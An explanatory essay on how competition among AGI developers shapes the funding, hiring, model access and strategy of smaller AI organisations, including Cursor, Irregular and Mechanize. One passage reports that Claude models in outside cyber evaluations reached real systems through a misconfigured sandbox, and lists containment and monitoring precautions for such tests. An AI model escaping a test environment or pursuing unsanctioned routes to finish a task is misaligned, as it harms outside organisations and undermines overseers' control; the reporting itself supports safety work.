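# How the race between AGI developers shapes the priorities of smaller AI organisations

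## The race between AGI developers and the argument drawn from it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions differ, sometimes widely. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) uses the term for systems that could match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a narrower definition, an AI as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. He judges a model Anthropic released in November 2026 to be "almost" AGI by that definition.

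A few frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general models and compete to reach AGI. Many AI-adjacent companies and non-profits do work that depends on frontier AI or responds to it, but do not train frontier models themselves. Anyone who founds such an organisation has to choose its purpose, usually from capability work, safety work and education.

Capability work makes AI systems able to do more, and it includes supplying data, tasks or tools to the companies that train them. Cognition, which makes AI coding software, does this kind of work. According to AIAIAI.FYI's news aggregator, *Models & labs*, Cognition trained its latest coding model on top of a publicly downloadable base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cognition could therefore improve the model at programming without paying to build one from scratch.

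Safety work aims to reduce the harm AI systems do. It covers testing, monitoring, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and alignment research (how to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, was one of the outside groups that tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

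Education means teaching the public, students or future AI safety staff. People in the field call training future staff "field-building". 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, publishes a guide to working in AI policy and strategy, and Scott Alexander points readers to it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

Capability and safety research overlap more than these definitions suggest. Researchers have long argued over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The method makes a model both less harmful and easier to sell. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) counts RLHF as safety research, on the ground that the company's later safety techniques would have been impossible without it. Alexander compares the AI field to a "fossil fuel community" in which oil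 companies and environmental campaigners go to the same parties. When he wrote, two of the biggest AI safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, which he called the two biggest capability companies.

### How the race framing arose

The race framing treats AI development as a contest decided by who arrives first. It predates every AI product now on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic were each founded partly in response to an existing company.

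DeepMind was the first of the AGI developers. Its co-founder Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, has said that it might be best to pause when superintelligence is near and study the systems in minute detail. Alexander suggests, in what he labels as speculation, that DeepMind hoped to gather the talent in one place under careful leaders so that nobody would have to hurry. Google bought the company in 2014.

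On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk about AI. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the record of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was probably going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", structured so that the technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals. OpenAI launched publicly in December 2015, according to its own chronology.

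OpenAI and DeepMind were rivals from the day OpenAI launched. Hours before the launch, Altman told Musk that he expected DeepMind to make huge counter-offers to everyone at OpenAI, and proposed raising the whole team's pay in advance. Two months later, Musk warned Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that OpenAI would lose to DeepMind unless it got the best people in the world.

The founders also feared what the winner of the race might do with AGI. In September 2017 Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create one. They had the same worry about Musk, who in their view was negotiating for a structure that could leave him with absolute control. They also admitted that the thought of a financial return two or three years away had been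 driving their decisions. Mission drift is the usual name for what happens when a whole organisation gives way to that kind of pull and gradually moves from its founding purpose to what customers or funders pay for.

Alexander doubts that the founders of OpenAI could claim to have been preventing a race, since by creating the company they probably started one.

Anthropic came out of a different disagreement. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and, as Fortune (2023) reports, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that he and his colleagues had measured how models improve with more computation and data, and had concluded that the technology would have enormous economic and military consequences. He said OpenAI's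 leaders largely agreed with this forecast, but his group did not feel that they were serious about building the technology in the right way. In a 2026 Bloomberg interview quoted by Business Today (2026), he said more bluntly that he saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust. Daniela Amodei, speaking at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), said the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something". Both Amodeis gave these accounts years later, as leaders of OpenAI's main competitor. Altman's email is stronger evidence of motive, because he wrote it before there was a company to defend.

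In a 2023 document, Anthropic justified competing despite its safety concerns by arguing that the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a group that cares about safety needs such models. In the same document, the company warned that competitive races could lead corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems, and conceded that safety-minded research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Amodei says that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly because it was not sure it wanted to "kick off a race". OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

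By then people were describing governments as competitors too. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) records the common view that the United States must develop AGI before China does. A few months later Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company able to compete on equal terms with the American leaders in engineering, and that this worried him.

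### The contest in late 2026

The leading AGI developers are very close in both capability and finances. On a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Both companies have since released successors, and Parekh (2026), in the commentator's newsletter *AI*, puts their best public models level at about 174. Google is near them. On a separate index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* points out that this lead exists only at the model's maximum setting, and that the leading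 models tie at 62 at a more ordinary one. All three companies released new flagship models within ten days that month, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Parekh gives Anthropic annualised revenue of $81 billion and a market value of about $1.2 trillion, and OpenAI revenue heading for about $70 billion and a last private valuation of $1.25 trillion. No company has clearly reached AGI, though. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

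### From the race to a founder's choice

A contest between companies does not by itself tell anyone what to work on. The racing argument is the inference that gets from the contest to a recommendation. Altman's 2015 email holds a small version of it: AI is coming anyway, it matters who gets there first, so let us start a laboratory. He was deciding whether to found a frontier developer. Advocates now put the same reasoning to people whose organisations may have ten staff and no data centre, and the history of OpenAI and Anthropic is only indirect evidence about them. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

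1. AGI will come soon.
2. Arriving first, or being near those who do, decides much of the outcome.
3. Somebody will build AGI whatever any one actor does.
4. Work that pays off later, or far from the frontier, counts for little.
5. Therefore a founder should choose X.

Premise 1 is about timelines, meaning beliefs about when AGI or some other named level of AI will arrive. A predicted date means little unless the level is specified. In early 2025 Amodei expected, with 70 or 80 per cent confidence, that within two to four years models would equal Nobel laureates across many fields and do any job a person can do on a computer. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect a different milestone, AI that can train a more powerful successor without human help, as soon as the summer of 2027.

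The part of Premise 2 about arriving first concerns frontier developers. According to Forethought, the winner's identity might matter because some projects may be more likely than others to invest in safety, protect their models from theft, or avoid totalitarian rule. An economic model of the race described by the Harris School assumes that firms see enormous value in being first. In that model, a firm may keep racing simply because the others do. The part about being near the winner applies to smaller organisations. A supplier or an outside tester will never win the race, but on this view it can shape what the winner builds.

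Premise 3 is the inevitability argument, the claim that a technology will arrive whatever any one actor does, so abstaining changes little. Anthropic made a mild version of this argument in 2023, when it wrote that it might prefer a slower transition but had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated rather than the ones it hoped for.

The inevitability argument depends on counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. Suppose a woman drives her neighbour to the clinic. If the neighbour would otherwise have caught a bus and arrived ten minutes later, the lift saved ten minutes, but if there was no bus, the neighbour would have missed the appointment. Alexander applies this reasoning to AI companies when he asks what would happen if the developers most open to safety arguments slowed down. He answers that the lead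 would pass to companies such as Facebook, which cared less about safety, so the choice might be between superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 and superintelligence from Facebook in 2044. He says that he made up the dates and that a gap of thirty years would change the comparison. For a small organisation, the question is whether another start-up would have sold the same tool, or taught the same students, a few months later.

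Premise 4 depends on payoff delay, the time between starting a project and its first useful effect. Amodei says that Anthropic's interpretability team worked for about four years before its research had even a distant prospect of commercial value. A founder who expects AGI in two years and needs revenue to survive could not begin a project with that long a delay.

No particular kind of work follows from the first four premises. Advocates have to add a view about what is most valuable during the race, and their views differ, so founders hear opposite advice from people whose arguments all start with the race.

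Those who tell founders to build capability rely most on premise 3. If the systems are coming anyway, they say, a founder who helps to build them brings the benefits forward and adds little to the danger. Mechanize, a start-up that makes training environments for AI agents, is the best-known case. This position does not need premise 1, because a technology may be inevitable and still decades away. Other advocates of capability work would restrict it to particular kinds, favouring differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. They accept that AGI will arrive but deny that the order in which technologies arrive is fixed.

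Advocates of safety work usually accept premise 1 and the half of premise 2 about being near the leaders. They agree that somebody will build AGI, but think that whether it will be safe is not yet settled. Many also accept premise 4, so they prefer research that developers can use on current models.

Educators have to reject premise 4 or find a way around it. A student who starts a course this year may not do useful work for several years, and a better-informed public affects the outcome only indirectly. Some educators therefore doubt the short timeline in premise 1. Others accept it and teach short courses to people who can change jobs immediately.

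People who want to slow the race reject premise 3. They think the pace depends on decisions that companies, governments and voters can still change, and that a small organisation can help change them. They often accept premise 1, since a near date for AGI is a reason to act quickly. Some also reject premise 2, because they think coming first is worth little to a company that cannot control what it has built.

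## How the rivalry reaches smaller organisations through money, staff and access to models

Competition between AGI developers can change a small organisation's budget, staff or product even if its founder rejects every premise of the racing argument or has no view about AGI. Frontier developers approach many of the same investors as smaller companies and hire from the same pool of engineers. They also sell the models that many smaller organisations build on, and they are customers of some small firms.

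The evidence consists of individual cases from 2025 and 2026, mostly from press reports and companies' own statements. Some of these companies are worth billions of dollars and are small only compared with OpenAI or Google, so applying their experience to a ten-person non-profit takes some inference.

### Money

When the leading models perform about equally well, as they did in late 2026, a slight improvement can be worth a lot to a developer. Developers therefore pay for tools and tests that help them release a better model sooner. Investors see this spending, expect the suppliers to grow, and invest in them. A founder who wants to run a course for civil servants has nothing to offer those investors and must look for grants.

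Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests models before their release, has benefited from the rivalry. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, it announced an $80 million funding round in September 2025, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint Ventures, at a reported valuation of $450 million. The round came to more than $2 million for each of the firm's roughly 35 employees. Venture capital therefore does reach safety work, such as testing, when a developer is willing to buy it.

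That complicates the usual comparison between venture capital and philanthropy. Advocates of safety start-ups cite rough estimates of about $190 billion in venture investment in AI in 2025 and about $250 spent on capabilities for every dollar spent on safety. Neither is a primary count, and they measure different things, so dividing $190 billion by 250 to get $760 million does not give an estimate of safety funding. The venture total leaves out spending such as Google's, which funds much of its AI research from its own revenue. The ratio also depends on whether developers' in-house safety teams and RLHF count as safety spending. Irregular's $80 million would count as venture investment in the first estimate and as safety spending in the second.

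A few acquisitions could also make up much of any total for 2026. SpaceX paid $60 billion in shares for the maker of a single coding tool, an amount equal to nearly a third of all estimated AI venture investment in 2025. Anyone comparing the two years would first have to decide whether to count acquisitions.

Capability funding probably exceeds safety funding by a wide margin under any sensible definition. That ratio is of little use to a founder, who needs to know whether her own project can raise enough money. A teacher who needs $200,000 may find a grant more easily than a safety company can raise $20 million from investors. But only a few grantmakers fund the teacher's work, and if one of them changes its priorities, she may have no other source of funding. A company with a good business case can try another investor, but investors want growth, and their pressure is one cause of mission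 drift.

Some companies need computing power as well as cash, and their competitors may own it. The clearest case is Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI two months earlier. Cursor brought a product that programmers already used, and SpaceX brought its computers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that SpaceX could either buy Cursor outright for $60 billion or pay it a $10 billion break-up fee. SpaceX chose to buy in June. Cursor had entered the partnership to get computing power and ended up owned by a frontier developer, and its other suppliers had to decide whether to keep supplying it.

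### Staff

The rivals have competed for staff since the day OpenAI launched, and their offers have become very large. Drago writes in *Technocalvinism* that AI is shorter of talent than any other field in recent memory. He cites Meta's offer of $1 billion to one researcher, who refused it and reportedly agreed only after Meta added another $500 million. If those figures are right, the researcher's package was worth almost nineteen times Irregular's whole funding round.

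Drago reports the figures second-hand, and he has a stake in the subject. He co-founded a small company, Workshop Labs, and his essay urges talented people to build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. A single offer at the top of the market is also weak evidence of what an ordinary engineer earns.

A race could still push pay beyond a small employer's reach. Suppose a developer believes that hiring a certain researcher will bring its next model forward by a month, and that a month's lead is worth $100 million in sales. It could pay her $20 million and still expect to come out well ahead. A non-profit with a yearly budget of $3 million cannot match that, however much good she would do there. Nor can it offer her shares that may become valuable, as a start-up can. It is left with candidates who care more about its purpose than about pay, or whose skills the developers do not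 want. On this reasoning, organisations that do technical research should lose more people than those that teach or write about policy.

Large companies can also take a whole team at once. In December 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, made a $20 billion deal with Groq, a start-up that had been building a rival chip. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* calls the deal a purchase that brought over key members of Groq's team, including the chief executive. *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes it as a deal to license Groq's technology and hire its engineers.

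Nvidia is also paying to keep the staff of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It agreed to buy the company in September 2026. About $11.9 billion of the price goes to Hugging Face's investors, and up to about $1 billion more is equity for employees who join Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. A small organisation hoping to recruit one of those employees would have to persuade them to give up their share of that equity.

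People also move from large companies to small ones. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, who founded Irregular in 2023, had worked at IBM and in Google's research department. Others go from small organisations to large developers, as Andrej Karpathy did when he joined Anthropic after founding an education company. These few examples don't show which flow is larger. Measuring that would require records of where people go when they leave small organisations, and of how many posts stay empty because the best candidate went elsewhere.

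### Access to models

Many small companies build their product around a model that they access over the internet from OpenAI or Anthropic, paying for each use. This saves them the cost of training their own model but makes them dependent on a supplier that may come to see their owner as a competitor.

On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to the editor. It proposed 12 November as the last day and said it would provide no new models before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It cited Twitter, which it said had broken a contract after Musk bought it, and Musk's admission under oath that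 xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Musk admitted xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models. This practice, called distillation, lets a company get some of the benefit of a competitor's expensive research without paying for it.

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". In the same post, reproduced in International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, he said OpenAI accounted for about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic. Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

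OpenAI extended access when the shutoff date of 12 November came, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that averted the shutoff. By then SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra models that OpenAI had meant to withhold. OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

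Cursor got through this easily because it had advantages that few small companies share. Other suppliers already handled most of its traffic, one of those suppliers wanted more, and its new owner was large enough to negotiate with OpenAI as an equal. Its users could also have got round the cutoff by paying OpenAI directly and connecting their own accounts to the editor. A start-up that used OpenAI's models for its whole product would have had 76 days to rebuild it, with no guarantee of an extension.

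The case is also weaker evidence about rivalry than it first appears. OpenAI's complaint was about Musk's companies in particular, and it came a few months after Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI. Anthropic also competes with SpaceX's Grok models, but it responded to the same purchase by offering Cursor more. A race between developers can therefore cause a small company to lose one supplier and make another keener to serve it. The danger is greater for a company with only one supplier, or with a new owner that several developers distrust.

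One way to reduce the risk is to build on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, because the original developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy. Cursor built its coding model, Composer 2, on one such model, Kimi K2.5 from China's Moonshot AI. That choice exposed Cursor to the rivalry between governments. Two committees of the US House of Representatives spent several months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, and Cursor told them it would explore phasing such models out, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC story. The committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts. They also concluded that the United States has no open model that competes on both price and performance. If the ban takes effect and that conclusion is correct,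 a small firm that sells to the American government would have to pay more for its model or accept a worse one.

### Who owns the platforms

Small organisations depend on shared platforms as well as models, and Hugging Face is the largest of these platforms. NVIDIA, which is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, says that more than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models, and that more than 200,000 companies find or adapt AI there.

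Competition among larger companies helps to explain the purchase. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have been among Nvidia's major customers, but they are now developing their own chips so that they need fewer of Nvidia's. Fortune (2026) interprets the deal as a sign of how much Nvidia's future business depends on open-weight models. Someone who downloads a model from Hugging Face needs chips to run it, and may buy or rent Nvidia's. If that is the reason for the deal, Hugging Face has a new owner because of a contest its users had no part in.

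Hugging Face's users have lost nothing so far. Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of the company in the first half of 2027. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) leaves open whether Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products. Nvidia could do so without breaking Huang's promise, for example by making its own chips the default and requiring extra clicks to select others.

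US Department of Justice officials have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the platform to harm competitors, NDTV reports. They have also looked at Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which makes open-source software that helps run supercomputers. That purchase made some AI specialists worry about their access to the software, and Nvidia promised to keep supporting it too. The department's questions do not show that Nvidia has done anything wrong, and the inquiry may lead to no action.

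### Customers

Firms that sell to the developers depend on the race most directly. Irregular has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so four competitors share a supplier with about 35 employees. Having several customers should protect Irregular if one of them falls behind, but in the summer of 2026 a single fault affected all four.

Irregular tests whether a model can break into computer systems, in an environment that should have no internet connection. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached real systems in three such tests, because someone had misconfigured an outside evaluator's environment. Anthropic carried out its review with Irregular and had by then managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. OpenAI and Meta then reported their own cases, followed by Google in September. *One vendor,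 four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regards all these cases as one issue and that it told the four companies about it in late July.

Anthropic stopped all external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, a pause that lasted "several weeks" according to Reuters. Testers who had nothing to do with the fault therefore lost their access as well. By 31 August Anthropic had resumed the work on new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to commit to them:

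- Run tests in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and check the seal before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from that environment first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each task has a solution, because a model that cannot finish a task properly tends to look for other ways to do it.
- State in every prompt which targets and actions are off limits.
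- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

Most of these precautions are sensible, and Anthropic says it follows them in its own tests, but they cost money. A firm with $80 million can hire people to watch test runs, while a university group with two researchers may have to give up this kind of testing.

The pause is good evidence of how much power a developer has over its testers, but weak evidence about the race, because a company thinking only of speed would have been reluctant to delay its own tests. Customers can also lose access for reasons that don't involve a competitor. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that Anthropic suspended its latest models in June 2026, after opening one of them, Mythos, to more than 150 organisations that same month. Josh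 Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, thought it was too early to restrict access to Mythos.

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would remain customers of Irregular, perhaps because few firms can do the same tests. The harm to Irregular from losing one of them would depend on how much each pays, which a list of clients does not show. A company that sells training data may be easier to replace than a testing firm, and would then have less bargaining power.

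### A race or an investment boom

There appears to be no published survey of founders or non-profit leaders on whether the race changed their plans. The evidence therefore comes from individual cases, most of which would look much the same in an ordinary investment boom.

Investors who expect AI to be profitable will fund start-ups and bid up engineers' pay even if no developer cares about reaching AGI first. A smaller organisation that loses an engineer to a better-paid job therefore cannot tell from the resignation letter whether the rivalry was the cause. A village bakery that loses its baker to a hotel paying double is in the same position, since the hotel may have raised wages because a second hotel opened across the road or because tourists had filled every room.

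The cause matters to a founder because a boom and a race might end differently. A boom fades when investors stop expecting large returns, and engineers then become easier to hire. Developers in a race might keep bidding for engineers after returns have fallen, because each fears letting the others take the lead. A non-profit that expects a boom to end could reasonably wait a year to hire, while one that expects a long race should plan to work without the people it cannot afford.

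Of these cases, Cursor's is the hardest to explain by the investment boom. Rising investment gives a supplier no reason to turn away a paying customer, but a competitor's purchase of that customer does. However, Musk's history with OpenAI is another possible reason for the cutoff. The evidence would be stronger if a developer cut off a small company after a competitor with no such history bought it. The Hugging Face purchase is consistent with both the boom and the rivalry, since the boom gave Nvidia the money and its customers' chip projects gave it a motive.

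Relying on press reports also skews the choice of cases. Reporters cover a $60 billion takeover, but not the course a teacher decided not to start because her co-founder took a job at Google. Such less visible effects on small organisations may be the most common. A survey could find some of them if it recorded founders' plans early and followed up with the same people later. If founders were interviewed only afterwards, those whose products failed to sell might well blame the race.

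## The case for building capability, and the dispute over which kind

Some founders respond to the race by helping make AI more capable. The fullest defence of that choice comes from Mechanize, which Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched in April 2025 to automate all paid work. All three came from Epoch AI, which Besiroglu had co-founded in 2022. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reports that the company measured its market as the total of human wages, about $60 trillion a year worldwide. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic saw the launch as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to capability work at the frontier.

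Mechanize makes reinforcement learning environments, beginning with ones for software engineering. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and an environment is a simulated workplace where the model can earn those rewards. For example, the model might receive the code for an online shop whose checkout has stopped working, with an instruction to repair it. A grading program then tries to buy something, and gives a high grade if the purchase goes through and nothing else has broken. Over many thousands of attempts, training strengthens the behaviour that led to high grades. Mechanize says on its website that it sells these environments to the leading AI labs and trains no models itself.

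In 2026 Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. Its investors include Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. By August Google was discussing paying about $1.5 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Mechanize's technology, and planned to hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), which relays a Business Insider story based on four unnamed sources. That is about $43 million for each of the 35 employees reported in The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. Google's coding agents had fallen behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Mechanize had the means to train better ones.

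Google completed the hiring deal in September, according to Benzinga's *Google Boosts AI Coding Armory by Completing Mechanize AI Talent Deal* (2026). IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese account of the same news, reports that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile lists him at Google DeepMind from August. The $1.5 billion figure comes from reports of the talks, so Google may have paid a different amount.

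### The argument from inevitability

Mechanize's founders published their defence, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), in October 2025, when the company was six months old. They argue that the choice between building agents that take over whole jobs and building tools that help people do them is a false one, because somebody will build the agents anyway. They expect humanity to develop much the same technologies, in a similar order and form, whatever anyone decides now.

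Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that two people made independently at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought such coincidences were normal in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

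Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the Americas in 1519, the civilisation he found had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years, yet the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies, much as the Spanish did. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which different societies find when they are ready for it. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and of octopuses and their relatives, which evolved separately but work like very similar cameras.

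One objection is that people have held some technologies back. The United States, for example, nearly stopped expanding nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues reply that restraint is easy when a substitute exists, and a country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas. Nuclear weapons have no comparable substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as a counterexample but consider it weak, because cloning has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

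On this account, AI that can do entire jobs is more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power, because a country that refused it would fall behind. Tools that only assist workers are a poor substitute because they still need the workers. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues therefore expect employers to prefer full automation in the long run, and think a founder can only hasten it or wait for others to bring it about.

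They also claim that full automation is desirable. They expect it to produce great material abundance, medical cures that lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They think the benefits will probably far outweigh the downsides, so it is better to have the benefits sooner. They give this claim much less space than the claim that automation is inevitable, although a founder's decision depends more on whether automation is desirable.

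### What inevitability leaves open

The historical cases are good evidence that a useful and feasible invention seldom depends on one person. Without Bell, the world would still have had telephones, because Gray had nearly the same design. But a list of simultaneous inventions leaves out everything that a society could have invented and didn't, so it cannot show how often useful technologies fail to appear.

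The theory also doesn't predict dates precisely enough for this question. Barnett and colleagues treat the two years between affordable computing power and GPT-4 as a short gap. Two years is short in the history of aluminium, but it is the lower end of the range that Dario Amodei gave in early 2025 for the arrival of AI models equal to Nobel laureates. An organisation that shifted AI's arrival by two years in either direction would have a very large effect, and the timing would still be consistent with the theory.

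The order of inventions is also only partly fixed. Barnett and colleagues describe technology as a tree of dependencies, in which lens-grinding has to come before the telescope. Such a tree fixes the order only of inventions that depend on one another. Suppose a company could build four products on the same AI model: a tool that finds flaws in software, one that repairs them, a tutor and an automatic bookkeeper. If none of the four needs any of the others, they could appear in any of 24 orders, and investors, customers and founders decide which.

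The comparison with the Aztecs is too coarse to show what form a technology will take. Two empires can both have tax officials but differ greatly in whom they tax. Hospitals everywhere may end up using AI to read scans, but a founder cannot infer from this whether a radiologist will check the result or whether the hospital will own the system. One critic of Mechanize accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that people can still choose who owns the machines, how fast employers install them and who gets the proceeds.

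Other critics have answered the examples of failed restraint with examples of success. China kept the secret of silk production from the West for centuries, although anyone who obtained it stood to grow rich. Governments now hold far fewer nuclear weapons than they did at the height of the Cold War, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Information travelled slowly when China kept its secret, so the silk case is a poor guide to keeping software secret. The nuclear case is more relevant because it shows that governments could limit their stockpiles and refrain from using the weapons after failing to prevent their invention.

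Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a powerful technology, and deny only that they can avoid it forever. This concession is large because if governments could hold back full automation for as long as they have held back human cloning, most of the people now running AI organisations would have retired before it arrived.

### What three months are worth

A founder who builds capability to hasten AI is claiming that their work will make it arrive sooner. The founder needs to justify that effect separately, because the inevitability of AI cannot justify speeding it up. An invented example with simple numbers shows why.

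Suppose a developer is building a system that can do all the work of an insurance office, and a small supplier's training environments help it finish on 1 January instead of 1 April. The system would have been built anyway, and by summer the technology is the same as it would have been without the supplier. The supplier's counterfactual impact is what changes during those three months and anything that follows from it.

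Suppose the system saves customers $2 billion a month, and displaced staff lose $1 billion a month in wages while they look for other work. Using it three months earlier then saves customers $6 billion and costs staff $3 billion in wages, so on these figures the supplier has produced a net gain of $3 billion.

Suppose a safety test will be ready on 1 February and will catch a fault that has a 1 per cent chance of being present. If present, the fault would cause $500 billion of damage in January, so the expected loss is $5 billion. Without the supplier, the test is ready two months before the system. With the supplier, the system runs untested for a month, and the $3 billion gain becomes an expected loss of $2 billion.

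The result changes again if the supplier was easy to replace. Suppose a rival would have sold the developer nearly the same environments, so the supplier brought the system forward by only three days. The system would then arrive on 29 March, after the test, and the supplier's net effect would be a gain of about $100 million. All these numbers are made up, and they leave out who bears the losses, which many people would consider the main point. But they show that the supplier's work can be good, bad or nearly irrelevant even if the same technology is inevitable in each case.

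The stronger the evidence from simultaneous invention, the less difference Mechanize can make, and the less credit it can claim for cures that arrive early. If the company does bring automation forward by a useful amount, its founders need to show that earlier automation is better than later automation, not just better than none, because their own theory holds that automation is coming anyway.

Barnett has offered an argument of the right kind in reply to critics. He says that faster AI development could save billions of lives through medical breakthroughs, and that a pause would not meaningfully reduce the chance of AI systems seizing power by force. Even if it did, he thinks the risk is low enough to accept for the sake of those lives. He does not object in the same way to people handing power to AI systems peacefully, through law and trade. The disagreement is therefore about how large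 the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it. A reader who thinks safety researchers would use an extra year well can reject Barnett's conclusion while accepting the history of the telephone.

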